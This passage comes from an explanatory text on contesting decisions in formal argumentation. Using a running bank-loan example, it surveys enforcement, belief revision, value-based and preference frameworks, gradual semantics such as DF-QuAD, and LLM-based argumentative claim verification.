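3. If x is in the set and y attacks x, then some member of the set attacks y.

Each ordered pair of arguments has one soft condition, that the revised graph agrees with the original on whether the first argument attacks the second. The size of a revision is therefore the number of soft conditions it breaks.

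The loan graph has four ordered pairs, counting possible self-attacks. The solver cannot satisfy all four soft conditions, because *b* would still attack *a* and nothing would attack *b*. It can succeed by breaking one condition, either dropping the attack from *b* to *a* or adding one from *a* to *b*. Both solutions are optimal, and the encoding does not rank one above the other. The solver can use Jo's parental leave only if someone first adds it to the graph as argument *c*, with no attacks. Adding an attack from *c* to *b* then becomes a third solution that also breaks only one soft condition.

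With two arguments, a person could check every possible attack relation by hand. Ten arguments have 100 ordered pairs and therefore 2¹⁰⁰ possible relations, so a solver has to rule out large groups of them at once.

Strict enforcement under preferred semantics needs a loop. The solver finds a smallest change that makes the desired set admissible, and the program then checks whether a larger admissible set contains the desired one. If so, the program excludes that change and runs the solver again. On the loan graph, the solver might begin by deleting the attack from *b* to *a*. The program would reject this change because {a, b} is a larger admissible set. The next candidate, adding an attack from *a* to *b*, would pass the check.

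### Enforcement and belief revision

A different tradition asks how a rational reasoner should absorb information that conflicts with existing beliefs. Its best-known account is AGM, named after Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson. Haret, Wallner and Woltran, in *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, start from a later version of the AGM postulates by Katsuno and Mendelzon. If κ stands for the old beliefs and μ for the new information, the postulates require the following:

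1. The revised beliefs imply μ.
2. If μ is consistent with κ, the result is just κ and μ together.
3. If μ is consistent, so is the result.
4. The result depends on what κ and μ mean, regardless of how they are worded.
5. Revising by "μ and φ" gives at least what revising by μ and then adding φ would leave possible.
6. If φ is consistent with the beliefs revised by μ, the two procedures in the fifth postulate give the same result.

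Revision in this sense corrects a mistake about a world that has not changed. Doutre and Mailly contrast it with update, which records a change in the world. The bank should revise if it confused Jo with another customer, but update if Jo has since worked for three years without a break.

Several researchers have applied such postulates to argument graphs, treating extensions as possible states of belief. Doutre and Mailly describe operators by Coste-Marquis and colleagues that first keep the new extensions as close as possible to the old ones and only then minimise changes to the attacks. One simple measure of closeness is the number of arguments on which two extensions differ. The bank's original extension is {b}. Deleting the attack from *b* to *a* gives {a, b}, which differs by one argument, while adding *c* gives {a, c}, which differs by three. This measure therefore breaks the earlier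 tie in favour of deleting the attack, although nobody has given a reason for that change. The deletion keeps the bank's belief that Jo had career breaks but gives up the idea that they matter.

Haret and colleagues object that existing forms of enforcement can disrupt a reasoner's current views arbitrarily, and they propose axioms that preserve those views where possible. In propositional logic, revising the current views κ by a statement μ leaves only possibilities in which μ holds. Enforcing μ in their sense keeps every possibility that κ or μ allows, unless that would rule nothing out. In their example, a prime minister favours austerity and the public favours borrowing, so the prime minister proposes "austerity or borrowing". If the public instead rejects austerity, the same method would produce the tautology "austerity or no austerity", so some possibilities must be excluded. Revision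 and enforcement are duals, since enforcing μ on κ is equivalent to revising not-κ by not-μ and negating the result.

For argument graphs, admissible sets take the place of possibilities. The loan graph's admissible sets are ∅ and {b}, and Jo wants {a} to be admissible too. With *a* and *b* as the only arguments, the adapted axioms require the new admissible sets to be exactly ∅, {a} and {b}. The only graph on these two arguments that fits is the one in which *a* and *b* attack each other. This is the third change in the earlier table, and it makes Jo's position defensible without making the bank's indefensible. Deleting the attack fails because it would also make {a, b} admissible.

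Graphs raise a problem that propositional logic does not, because some collections of sets are not the admissible sets of any graph. For instance, if {a, b}, {a, c} and {b, c} are all admissible, then {a, b, c} must be too. Haret and colleagues solve this by adding the missing sets, but enforcement and revision are then no longer exact duals.

Enforcement that makes the fewest changes often fails to preserve existing views. Suppose Jo wants {a, c} to be admissible. Adding an attack from *c* to *b* is enough, though {b} then stops being admissible. Adding an attack from *b* to *c* as well would keep {b} admissible, but a method that minimises changes adds only the first attack. Haret and colleagues report that strict enforcement by normal expansions generally satisfies only the first of their six axioms, which requires the wanted sets to become admissible. They conclude that axioms need to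 be adapted to the kinds of change permitted. Preserving the other side's view can hurt the challenger, because a bank that uses grounded semantics or sceptical acceptance will still refuse the loan if *b* and *c* attack each other.

### Enforcing a conclusion

Jo wants a loan, and *a* is only one possible argument for it. The guarantee from Jo's sister would have secured the loan even with *a* defeated, so a search for ways to enforce {a} could miss the guarantee. In *Enforcing Sets of Formulas in Structured Argumentation*, Borg and Bex instead study which statements to add to a knowledge base so that the wanted conclusions follow from the accepted arguments. Their approach also allows for one new statement creating many arguments.

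In the settings they study, which have no preferences between arguments, new statements never remove a credulously accepted conclusion. Adding a consistent set of statements therefore makes any conclusion that follows from it credulously accepted. If the knowledge base contains only *p*, adding "not *p*" makes "not *p*" credulously accepted alongside *p*. Credulous acceptance can thus mean little, since a challenger could succeed just by contradicting the bank. Sceptical enforcement is harder, because under preferred and stable semantics it is possible exactly when some addition makes the conclusion follow from every maximal consistent subset of the enlarged knowledge base. Adding "not *p*" does not achieve this, because {p} remains one of those subsets and "not *p*" does not follow from it.

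Borg and Bex's practical example is a Dutch police system that takes complaints about online trade fraud. It has rules based on Dutch fraud law and a list of "queryables", facts it can obtain by questioning the citizen or searching a database, such as how much the citizen paid or whether the police already know the suspect. The enforcement question is which of these facts would establish fraud. Nobody can choose the answers, so the purpose of enforcement here is to decide what to ask next. Borg and Bex establish when enforcement is possible but leave for future work a method of finding the right additions.

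### Preparing for replies that may not come

Enforcement normally assumes a known graph, but Jo may not know what the bank will say next. Control argumentation frameworks, which Dimopoulos, Mailly and Moraitis introduced in 2018, represent this uncertainty by dividing the graph into three parts. The fixed part is certain. The uncertain part contains arguments and attacks that may be present, and conflicts whose direction is unknown. The control part contains arguments that the agent can choose to use. A choice of control arguments is called a configuration, and each way of resolving the uncertainty is called a completion.

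Suppose Jo has already submitted *c*, so the fixed part is the chain in which *c* attacks *b* and *b* attacks *a*. The uncertain part is *h*, the possible reply that the leave ended a year before Jo returned to work, which would attack *c*. Jo also holds a certificate giving a later end date, and can use it as a control argument *k* that attacks *h*. There are two completions:

| | *h* is absent | *h* is present |
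|---|---|---|
| Jo leaves out *k* | {a, c}: loan | {b, h}: refusal |
| Jo includes *k* | {a, c, k}: loan | {a, c, k}: loan |

Including the certificate secures the loan in both. Mailly (2020), in *Possible Controllability of Control Argumentation Frameworks*, calls this necessary controllability and adds a weaker notion, possible controllability, which requires success in at least one completion. Without the certificate, Jo's case would be only possibly controllable. Mailly compares necessary controllability to the task of a prosecutor and possible controllability to that of a defence lawyer, who needs to show only that the client may be innocent.

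The guarantee covers only the listed uncertainties, so a reply that Jo failed to foresee could still defeat *c*. The definition also lets only control arguments attack other control arguments. Jo's plan therefore assumes that the bank will not dispute the certificate, which a real bank might well do. To model that risk, Jo would have to move the certificate from the control part to the fixed or uncertain part, where the bank can attack it.

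In simulated negotiation, agents have used control frameworks to represent what they know about each other. Baumann and colleagues report that control arguments raised the rate of agreement in their experiments, even when much of the opponent's graph was uncertain.

### Does a forced verdict have any merit?

The definition of enforcement does not require that the desired set deserve acceptance, so the bank can use the same algorithm against Jo. Once *c* is in the graph, enforcing {b} takes one attack, the same number Jo needed to enforce {a}. Since adding new arguments can enforce any conflict-free set, finding a solution is not evidence that the challenger is right.

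One reply is to restrict the permitted changes. Baumann and colleagues discuss constraints such as a rule that anything that attacks part of an argument must also attack the whole. The MaxSAT encoding makes it easy to protect an attack by turning its soft condition into a hard one. Suppose the bank protects the attack from *b* to *a* as lending policy and bars existing arguments from gaining new attacks. With only *a* and *b* in the graph, the solver now finds no solution. If the bank also lists *c* as a claim that applicants may prove, and allows it to attack *b*, there is exactly one minimal solution. The bank could then advise Jo that evidence of parental leave would change the decision. If the solver still found no solution, Jo would know that only contesting the policy itself could change the decision.

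Weights offer less rigid protection. Doutre and Mailly describe weighted distances that give some kinds of change priority over others. A bank could count deleting an attack as ten changes and adding a documented argument as one. This would break the tie in Jo's favour, but someone would have to justify the weight of ten.

Constraints protect bad reasons as well as good ones. If the attack from *b* to *a* reflects a prejudice against people who take parental leave, protecting it prevents anyone from challenging the most objectionable part of the bank's reasoning, so it matters who sets the constraints. Constraints also cannot establish that *c* is true. A solver can show that proof of parental leave would be enough for Jo to get the wanted verdict, but someone at the bank still has to read the letter and decide whether to believe it.

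## Contesting the ranking of values

Jo might accept every fact in the bank's file, and even agree that career breaks are a reason for caution, but still think the refusal is wrong because the bank cares too much about risk and too little about access to credit. In *Persuasion in Practical Argument Using Value-based Argumentation Frameworks*, Bench-Capon (2003) extends argument graphs to represent such disagreements about values. He follows the philosopher Chaïm Perelman, who held that people can disagree about what to do without either side making an error of logic or calculation. For example, two people may agree that higher taxes promote equality and lower taxes promote enterprise, but disagree about whether equality or enterprise matters more.

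### How a ranking decides which attacks succeed

A value-based argumentation framework extends Dung's graph with a set of values, a function val that assigns one value to each argument, and a set of audiences, which are parties identified by how they rank the values. An attack from x to y fails for an audience that ranks val(y) above val(x). Otherwise the attack succeeds, and x defeats y. To reach a verdict, the system deletes the failed attacks and applies an ordinary semantics to the remaining graph.

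In the original loan graph, *b* (the career breaks) attacks *a* (the argument for the loan). Let *a* promote access to credit and *b* promote prudence. The results in the table are the same under grounded, preferred and stable semantics.

| Ranking | Does *b* defeat *a*? | Extension | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prudence above access | yes | {b} | refusal |
| Access above prudence | no | {a, b} | loan |
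| Neither above the other | yes | {b} | refusal |

The arguments, the attack and the assigned values are the same in every row, so only the ranking changes the extension. Ranking access first gives the same extension as deleting the attack, but the attack stays in the graph and would succeed again for a more cautious audience. The last row shows that Jo gains nothing by persuading the bank that the two values matter equally.

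Rankings also resolve many of the deadlocks that plain graphs leave open. Bench-Capon proves that if no cycle of attacks consists entirely of arguments with the same value, each complete ranking gives exactly one preferred extension, and it is not empty. This is because every cycle then includes an attack on an argument whose value ranks higher than the attacker's. That attack fails, which breaks the cycle. Since there is only one preferred extension, credulous and sceptical acceptance give the same result.

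### Acceptance by some audiences or by all

An argument is subjectively acceptable if at least one audience accepts it, and objectively acceptable if every audience does. An argument that no audience accepts is indefensible. In the loan graph, *b* is objectively acceptable because nothing attacks it, while *a* is only subjectively acceptable.

An argument can be objectively acceptable even if the plain graph would not accept it. Dunne and Bench-Capon (2004), in *Complexity in Value-Based Argument Systems*, discuss Hal, a diabetic who has lost his insulin and can survive only by taking some from Carla's house. Three of their arguments form a cycle:

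- *L*: Hal may take the insulin, because otherwise he will die (life). This attacks *R*, since Hal would be right to save himself even if he could never replace the insulin.
- *P*: Hal must not take it, because it belongs to Carla (property). This attacks *L*.
- *R*: Hal must replace it afterwards (property). This attacks *P*, because replacement respects Carla's rights.

Without values, the only preferred extension is empty. If life ranks first, *P* does not defeat *L*, and *L* defeats *R*, so the extension is {*L*, *P*}. If property ranks first, *L* does not defeat *R*, and *R* defeats *P*, so the extension is {*L*, *R*}. Both audiences agree that Hal may take the insulin but disagree about whether he must replace it.

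Checking one ranking is quick, but *k* values have *k*! complete rankings. Two values need only two checks, while ten have 3,628,800 rankings. Dunne and Bench-Capon establish how hard the general questions are when no cycle has a single value:

| Question | Complexity |
|---|---|
| Does this particular audience accept the argument? | linear time |
| Does at least one audience accept it? | NP-complete |
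| Does every audience accept it? | co-NP-complete |
| Does acceptance require one given value to rank above another? | Dᵖ-complete |

Co-NP-complete problems are like NP-complete ones, except that a computer can quickly check a counterexample, which here is a ranking that rejects the argument. The proof for the second row translates logical formulas into graphs. Each variable becomes a pair of values, and ranking the first above the second represents setting the variable to true. Each clause becomes an argument that attacks the target, and only a ranking that makes the clause true can defeat that argument. Some audience therefore accepts the target exactly when some assignment of truth values satisfies the formula.

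The last row concerns what Dunne and Bench-Capon call a critical pair. Access and prudence form one for *a*, because an audience accepts *a* only if it ranks access higher. Dᵖ problems combine an NP question with a co-NP question. Dunne and Bench-Capon conclude that searching for critical pairs in general is probably not worth the effort. They add that a real dispute usually involves only a few audiences, and a system can check each of those quickly.

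### Ranking the arguments themselves

Preference-based frameworks, introduced by Amgoud and Cayrol, rank arguments directly. This makes it too easy to get the verdict one wants, since, as Dunne and Bench-Capon point out, any argument can be accepted if placed at the top of the ranking. Ranking values instead limits this somewhat, because raising one argument also raises every other argument that promotes the same value.

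Zaninotto, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *On the Existence of an Inverse Solution for Preference-Based Reductions in Argumentation*, study a more demanding version of the problem. They ask whether some ranking of the arguments would give each one its desired status (accepted, rejected or undecided), and show that in most cases an algorithm can answer this in polynomial time. As with the enforcement methods in the previous section, Jo learns what the bank would have to prefer, but the bank gets no reason to prefer it.

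They cover four common ways of applying a preference to an attack. If the bank prefers *a* to *b*, the four methods treat the loan graph differently:

| Method | Attacks afterwards | Preferred extensions |
|---|---|---|
| Delete an attack on a preferred argument | none | {a, b} |
| Reverse it | *a* attacks *b* | {a} |
| Delete it only if the two arguments attack each other | *b* attacks *a* | {b} |
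| Keep a one-way attack and add its reverse | *a* and *b* attack each other | {a} and {b} |

The same preference can therefore lead to a loan, a refusal or a deadlock. Value-based frameworks use the first method, which *The Effect of Preferences in Abstract Argumentation Under a Claim-Centric View* (2022) describes as the most common.

The first method accepts both sides of the conflict, which many people seem not to do. Bodanza and Freidin (2023), in *Confronting value-based argumentation frameworks with people's assessment of argument strength*, gave students an argument for convicting someone on the evidence, and a reply that the evidence was obtained illegally. Nine students agreed that the first argument promotes evidence and the second promotes legality, and ranked evidence higher. Under a value-based framework, they should have accepted both arguments, but only one did. The other eight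 accepted only the argument for conviction, as reversing the attack would predict. The sample is small, but the result suggests that a bank should explain an extension like {a, b} carefully. If the bank grants the loan, customers may assume it has dropped its objection.

### What a new ranking cannot change

A ranking can delete attacks but cannot add any, so every audience accepts an argument that nothing attacks. Nothing attacks *b*, so Jo cannot use a ranking to have it rejected, and *b* may still defeat other arguments. Suppose *b* also attacks the argument "charge Jo the lower interest rate, because Jo is a safe borrower", which promotes prudence. Because *b* promotes prudence too, this attack succeeds under every ranking. With access ranked first, Jo would get the loan but pay the higher rate.

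The bank could protect its refusal in the same way by restating *b* as "applicants with career breaks default more often, which leaves less money to lend to others". This version promotes access to credit, as *a* does, so it defeats *a* however the values are ranked. Jo would have to attack it with another argument, perhaps evidence that people returning from leave repay as reliably as anyone else.

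Users also cannot contest facts by changing the ranking, because Bench-Capon treats fact as a value that every audience must rank highest. This again rules out wishful thinking. If the bank labels *b* as fact, *b* defeats *a* whatever Jo values. A fair graph would use separate arguments for the fact that Jo had career breaks and the judgement that they should count against a loan, so that Jo could use a ranking to contest the judgement.

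A new ranking can also backfire. Suppose the file contains two more arguments:

- *m*: "lending to Jo would use up money for two applicants whom no other bank will serve", which promotes access and attacks *a*;
- *n*: "those two applicants are likelier than Jo to default", which promotes prudence and attacks *m*.

If prudence ranks first, *n* defeats *m*, but *b* defeats *a*. If access ranks first, *b* no longer defeats *a*, but *n* no longer defeats *m*, and *m* defeats *a* because the two share a value. So *a* is indefensible, although one ranking would protect it from *b* and the other from *m*. If *b* were absent, Jo would need the bank to rank prudence above access, the value her own argument promotes. Bench-Capon describes a similar version of the insulin case, in which the argument for saving Hal's life is acceptable only to audiences that rank life below property.

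### Disputing which value an argument promotes

Since labels matter so much, Jo may want to dispute them. Atkinson and Bench-Capon (2021), in *Value-based Argumentation*, explain how arguments acquire their values. Under their scheme for practical arguments, we should perform an action in certain circumstances to bring about new circumstances, which realise a goal and so promote a value. They list seventeen critical questions that can produce attacks on such an argument. Some concern the value, such as whether the goal promotes it, whether the action has a side effect that demotes it, and whether it is a legitimate value. Jo could accept that prudence should come first and still deny that refusing parents after leave is prudent.

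In *Arguments About Values*, Verheij (2013) models such disputes in DefLog, a language that extends Dung's theory, so that a value assignment can be the conclusion of an argument. People often disagree about these assignments. In another experiment, Bodanza and Freidin gave 64 students a version of the insulin case in which one argument allowed the insulin to be taken if it was later replaced. Bench-Capon had assigned this argument to property, but only one student linked it to property alone. About 38% linked it only to life, 31% to both values and 30% to neither.

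*Preference-based argumentation* (Kaci and van der Torre, 2007) also allows an argument to promote several values at once. Bodanza and Freidin define a variant in which an attack fails only if the target promotes some value that ranks above all the attacker's values. Under this rule, if the bank said that *b* promotes both prudence and access, putting access first would no longer help Jo. A party can therefore decide the verdict as effectively by assigning values to arguments as by ranking the values.

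### Arguing for a ranking

So far, an audience has only had to state its ranking, and nobody could question it. *Reasoning about preferences in argumentation frameworks* (Modgil, 2009) introduced extended frameworks in which preferences are open to argument. An argument that expresses a preference attacks an attack between two other arguments. *Integrating Object and Meta-Level Value Based Argumentation* (Modgil and Bench-Capon, 2007) gives an example in which the BBC forecasts sunshine and CNN forecasts rain. One speaker prefers the BBC as more trustworthy, while the other cites statistics showing that CNN is more accurate. These two preferences conflict, so the second speaker adds that statistics are a better basis for comparison than instinct, and the forecast of rain is accepted.

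*Reasoning about Preferences in Structured Extended Argumentation Frameworks* (Modgil and Prakken, 2010) defines defeat and acceptability relative to a set of arguments S. An argument y defeats x if y attacks x and no argument in S attacks that attack. S makes x acceptable if, for every argument that defeats x, some member of S defeats that argument. S must also be able to protect the defeats it relies on from preference arguments that would cancel them.

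Suppose Jo adds *p*: "for small loans, access should come before prudence, because a default would cost the bank little". This attacks the attack from *b* to *a*. The grounded procedure runs as follows:

1. F(∅) = {b, p}, because nothing attacks *b* or *p*. The empty set contains no preference argument, so *b* still defeats *a*.
2. F({b, p}) = {a, b, p}, because *p* is now in the set and cancels the attack on *a*.
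3. Applying F again adds nothing, so the bank grants the loan.

Suppose the bank now answers *p* with *q*, "prudence should come before access, because the bank lends its depositors' money". Because *p* and *q* attack each other, the grounded procedure accepts neither. It stops at {b}, so the bank refuses the loan. The two preferred extensions are {a, b, p} and {b, q}.

To break the deadlock, Jo needs a reason to prefer *p* to *q*. This could be *r*, "the bank's published policy puts access first for small loans", which attacks the attack from *q* to *p*. The procedure then gives {b, r}, {b, p, r} and finally {a, b, p, r}, so Jo gets the loan. The bank could also reply to *r*, for instance by arguing that the policy is out of date.

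Modgil and Bench-Capon show how to turn a framework with levels like these into an ordinary Dung graph in which the same original arguments are accepted. The attack from *b* to *a* becomes a chain in which *b* attacks "*b* is not acceptable", which attacks "*b* defeats *a*", which attacks *a*. Jo's *p* then attacks "*b* defeats *a*". Software for ordinary argument graphs can therefore also handle disputes about rankings.

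### How far each challenge reaches

Suppose the file also contains the earlier objection *d* (low income), which promotes prudence and is unanswered. If Jo proves that the breaks were parental leave, she defeats *b* but not *d*, so the bank still refuses. If the bank instead ranks access above prudence, both attacks fail and Jo gets the loan, although nobody has shown that Jo can afford it.

In a framework with only these two values, one preference settles every conflict between them, however many attacks that involves. Bench-Capon considers this an advantage. But if all the bank's customers share the ranking, accepting Jo's complaint about career breaks would also disable prudence-based objections to applicants with large debts or a history of default.

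In an extended framework, Jo can limit the effect by aiming *p* only at the attack from *b*, which leaves the one from *d* intact. Another way is to let priorities depend on context. *CAVA* (McKinlay, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2026) does this, with more specific contexts overriding general ones. Its running example is a garden sprinkler that normally puts watering the garden above saving water. A bank could similarly put prudence first in general but access first when a career break was for parental leave. However, narrower rankings need more justification, because someone has to explain why parental leave deserves an exception and, say, a long illness does not.

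A factual challenge affects fewer conflicts than a new ranking but can persuade more audiences. If Jo adds *c* (parental leave) as a fact, *c* defeats *b* under every ranking. With *d* absent, *a* becomes objectively acceptable, so even a bank that puts prudence first should grant the loan. A new ranking helps Jo only if the bank adopts it.

This advantage holds only if the fact is settled. If the bank has evidence against *c*, the two factual claims attack each other and no ranking of values can resolve the conflict. Bench-Capon lets the person being persuaded resolve such doubts however they like, so a bank that distrusts Jo's letter could still refuse.

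### Whether users should have to give reasons

One view is that a ranking belongs to the person who holds it. Atkinson and Bench-Capon draw on the philosopher John Searle, who argued that perfectly rational people with perfect information could still disagree because their values differ. In their example, Sarah cannot go on holiday if she buys a new car, but she can ignore that objection to the holiday if she prefers the holiday to the car. A system that advises Sarah on how to spend her own money has little reason to make her defend that preference, because she will bear most of the consequences. A ranking she had to justify to a machine might also represent her wishes less well than one she only had to state.

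Jo's loan is different, because the bank and its other customers would bear part of the cost of a default. Atkinson and Bench-Capon distinguish persuasion, where the person being persuaded sets the ranking, from deliberation, where neither side can impose a ranking and they must find one acceptable to all. Jo is trying to persuade the bank, so if this is treated as persuasion, the bank's ranking counts. Jo's right to value access above prudence doesn't oblige the bank to lend on that basis, let alone to change a ranking that governs other customers.

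Another reason to ask for a justification is that a ranking may restate the verdict someone wants. In the two-argument loan graph, asking the bank to put access first amounts to asking for the loan. Bodanza and Freidin tested how stable rankings are by giving 74 students two versions of a criminal case that swapped the arguments for conviction and acquittal. About a fifth changed the relative importance of evidence and legality between the versions. Most of those who changed moved between ranking the values equally and unequally, with a slight tendency to favour whichever value helped the accused. Most students kept their ranking, so we should not dismiss every stated ranking as a rationalisation. A bank's ranking may also be a rationalisation, especially if the bank wrote it to defend an existing policy.

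The reasons for a ranking can come from outside the dispute. *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI* (2025) models a bank customer's claim for a refund after an unauthorised payment. It bases the ranking on what courts typically prioritise, and puts customer protection first because the bank must refund such payments immediately even if it has complied with the law. Under this ranking, which neither side chose, the customer's main argument defeats the bank's.

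People who are required to give reasons for their ranking of values can still disagree. Atkinson and Bench-Capon note that almost a fifth of US Supreme Court decisions between 2000 and 2018 were split five to four. They do not consider the minority irrational, but the dissenting judges still have to explain their view. A lender whose decisions affect many people could reasonably require both itself and its challengers to explain their rankings.

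The requirement risks falling mainly on the challenger. In the worked example, *q* blocked Jo's *p* without being the better argument, because a deadlock between the two leaves *b* in force under grounded semantics. The bank did not need *q* until Jo said something about values. A designer could place the requirement on the bank first by adding the argument "the bank has not justified putting prudence first", which would cancel the attack from *b* to *a* until the bank answered it.

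## Contesting numerical strengths and weights

When arguments have numerical strengths, a good objection can improve the score behind a verdict, but not by enough to change the verdict. How far the score moves depends on the gradual semantics, the formula that turns base scores into final strengths. One widely used formula is DF-QuAD (discontinuity-free quantitative argumentation debate), which Rago and colleagues introduced in 2016.

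### How DF-QuAD computes a strength

DF-QuAD first combines the final strengths of an argument's attackers, v₁ to vₙ, into one number:

vₐ = 1 − (1 − v₁)(1 − v₂)…(1 − vₙ)

It combines the supporters into vₛ in the same way. If there are no attackers or no supporters, the corresponding number is 0. With a base score of v₀, the final strength is:

- v₀ − v₀(vₐ − vₛ) if the attack is at least as strong as the support;
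- v₀ + (1 − v₀)(vₛ − vₐ) if the support is stronger.

If *a* (the argument for Jo's loan) has a base score of 0.5 and *b* (the career breaks) has a base score of 0.8, then *b* keeps its 0.8 because nothing attacks it, and *a* ends at 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.10. Jo then adds *c* (parental leave), which has a base score of 0.9 and attacks *b*. This lowers *b* to 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.08, and *a* rises to 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.08 = 0.46.

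In the graph without numbers, *c* fully reinstated *a*. Here, even an excuse of strength 1 would only bring *a* back to 0.5, because removing attackers cannot raise an argument above its base score. If the bank lends only above 0.6, Jo needs a supporting argument as well as an excuse, such as "Jo has banked here for ten years and never missed a payment". If that argument has strength 0.6, *a* has strength 0.40 while *b* is unanswered and 0.76 once Jo adds *c*.

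A different formula can give a different verdict. The quadratic energy semantics adds up the supporters' strengths and subtracts the attackers' strengths to get E. It then moves the argument's strength from its base score towards 1 if E is positive, or towards 0 if E is negative, covering a fraction E²/(1 + E²) of the distance.

| Graph | *a* under DF-QuAD | *a* under quadratic energy |
|---|---|---|
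| *b* attacks *a* | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| The same, with *c* attacking *b* | 0.46 | 0.42 |
| *b* attacks *a*, and the payment record supports *a* | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| The same, with *c* attacking *b* | 0.76 | 0.51 |

With a cut-off of 0.6, Jo's excuse and payment record together are enough to get the loan under DF-QuAD but not under quadratic energy. Jo could reasonably contest the choice of formula, though few applicants would know that they could.

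Under DF-QuAD, a sound objection can also have no effect. If *b* had strength 1, vₐ would be 1 regardless of *a*'s other attackers. Jo could then completely refute a second attacker, such as low income, without changing *a*'s strength.

### Arguments and scores from a language model

Someone has to supply the arguments and their base scores. Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024), in *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, give this job to a large language model (LLM). Their system, ArgLLM, judges whether a claim is true in three steps:

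1. The model writes one argument for the claim and one against it. In a deeper version, it also writes an argument for and against each of those, which makes seven arguments including the claim.
2. In a separate prompt, the model rates from 0% to 100% how compelling each argument is. These ratings become the base scores.
3. DF-QuAD computes the claim's final strength, and the system answers "true" if this is above 0.5.

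The claim itself starts either at a neutral 0.5 or at the model's own confidence in it.

The graph faithfully explains how the scores led to the verdict, because the last step is a fixed calculation, but not why the model gave an argument a score of 0.9 rather than 0.6. Freedman and colleagues acknowledge that such ratings are subjective and that people would probably disagree widely about them.

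A user can contest the verdict by changing a base score or adding an argument. In one example, the system wrongly judges a claim false, largely because of an opposing argument rated 0.9. A user who spots a fallacy in that argument can lower its score to 0.5, which changes the verdict to true.

Freedman and colleagues prove two properties that make such changes predictable. An argument is "pro" if the path from it to the claim contains an even number of attacks, and "con" if the number is odd. Under DF-QuAD, raising a pro argument's base score never lowers the claim's final strength, and raising a con argument's base score never increases it. The same holds for adding a pro or con argument. A justified correction may still have no effect, as with the low-income objection above. Quadratic energy satisfies stricter versions of these properties.

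Both properties assume that the graph is a tree, in which each argument has only one path to the claim. This rules out the kind of backfire that Jo risked earlier with *f*, the complaint about the employer's records, which attacked both an objection and the answer to another objection. A tree would need two copies of *f*, and Jo could then raise the score of the helpful copy without changing the other.

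The experiments used three sets of 500 claims, half of them true, adapted from existing question sets. TruthfulClaim covers common misconceptions, StrategyClaim requires several steps of reasoning, and MedClaim comes from medical board exams. The seven main models date from 2023 and 2024 and are far behind current ones, so the accuracies are useful mainly for comparing methods. The table gives results for GPT-4o mini and the larger GPT-4o, which the researchers tested only on MedClaim. The ArgLLM columns show results for the three-argument version.

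| Claims and model | Direct question | Step-by-step reasoning | Confidence alone | ArgLLM, neutral start | ArgLLM, confidence as start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulClaim, GPT-4o mini | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| StrategyClaim, GPT-4o mini | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| MedClaim, GPT-4o mini | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.71 |
| MedClaim, GPT-4o | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.83 |

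Freedman and colleagues conclude that ArgLLMs perform about as well as step-by-step reasoning while also being contestable. But in these rows, adding arguments to the model's confidence improves accuracy by at most 0.02, and starting from a neutral score lowers it by 0.05 to 0.09 compared with confidence alone. The arguments helped some other models more. Mixtral's accuracy on TruthfulClaim, for example, rose from 0.77 to 0.81. For the GPT-4o models, though, most of the accuracy came from the claim's starting score. That score is the only number in the graph with no argument behind it, so a user who wants to contest it has no reasoning to examine.

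The researchers had not yet tested the system with human users, so there is no evidence on whether people would correct bad scores more often than spoil good ones.

### Solving for the edge weights

ArgLLM users change a number and see how this affects the verdict. Yin, Potyka and colleagues (2026) start from the desired result instead in *Contestability in Edge-Weighted Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Frameworks*, which develops their 2025 preprint. A user specifies the strength an argument should have, and an algorithm looks for edge weights between 0 and 1 that produce it. The arguments, attacks, supports and base scores stay fixed. This is a numerical counterpart of enforcement.

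The strength of each attacker or supporter is multiplied by the weight of its edge. Yin and colleagues describe a base score as prior belief in an argument and an edge weight as the argument's relevance. Their main application is film recommendation, where base scores come from reviews and weights represent how much a user cares about acting, themes or writing. Weights allow finer corrections than base scores. For example, Ben Affleck both acted in and co-wrote *The Town*, so a user who disagrees about his effect on the acting can change the weight of that edge without changing his effect on the writing.

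In a graph without cycles, two extreme settings of the weights determine the range of strengths an argument can attain. The argument is strongest when every support in the graph has weight 1 and every attack has weight 0. It is weakest when attacks on it have weight 1, supports for it have weight 0, and all other supports have weight 1 and all other attacks weight 0. Under the semantics studied, strength varies continuously with the weights, so every value between these limits is also attainable.

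For Jo, let *u* be the weight of the attack from *b* to *a* and *w* the weight of the attack from *c* to *b*. DF-QuAD then gives:

strength of *a* = 0.5 − 0.4*u*(1 − 0.9*w*)

The maximum is 0.50, at *u* = 0, so no change of weights can take Jo past a cut-off of 0.6. The minimum is 0.10, at *u* = 1 and *w* = 0.

Yin and colleagues illustrate the problem with a film that scores about 0.83 and a user who would prefer 0.3, which changes to the film's supporters and attacker cannot achieve. The example uses a semantics modelled on neural networks, in which the score is a logistic function of a sum. A score of 0.83 corresponds to a sum of about 1.56. The film's supporters, acting and themes, have strengths of 0.168 and 0.121, so removing them lowers the sum by at most 0.289. Its one attacker, writing, can subtract at most 0.02. The sum therefore stays at about 1.25 or higher, and the score stays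 above 0.77. The film scores well mainly because of its base score, so a user who wants 0.3 has to dispute the base score.

For each edge, Yin and colleagues compute the derivative of the disputed strength with respect to that edge's weight. They call this derivative a gradient-based relation attribution explanation. A positive value means that a small increase in the weight would raise the strength. The sign stays the same whatever the edge's weight if the paths from the edge to the disputed argument all contain an even number of attacks or all contain an odd number. If some paths contain an even number and others an odd number, the sign may change as the weight changes, so increasing the weight might move the strength in the desired direction at first and then in the opposite direction.

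The algorithm repeatedly adjusts every weight in the direction that brings the strength closer to the target, in proportion to the weight's gradient, and keeps each weight between 0 and 1. It stops when the strength is within 0.01 of the target or after 1,000 rounds. If the strength is still not that close after 1,000 rounds, the algorithm tries again from a different starting point.

Suppose the bank gave Jo's letter only half weight, so that *u* = 1 and *w* = 0.5, and Jo asks for 0.46. The gradients are −0.22 for *u* and 0.36 for *w*. With a fixed step of half the gradient, the algorithm proceeds as follows:

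| Round | *u* (breaks against loan) | *w* (leave against breaks) | Strength of *a* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.280 |
| 1 | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.362 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.421 |
| 3 | 0.76 | 0.99 | 0.466 |
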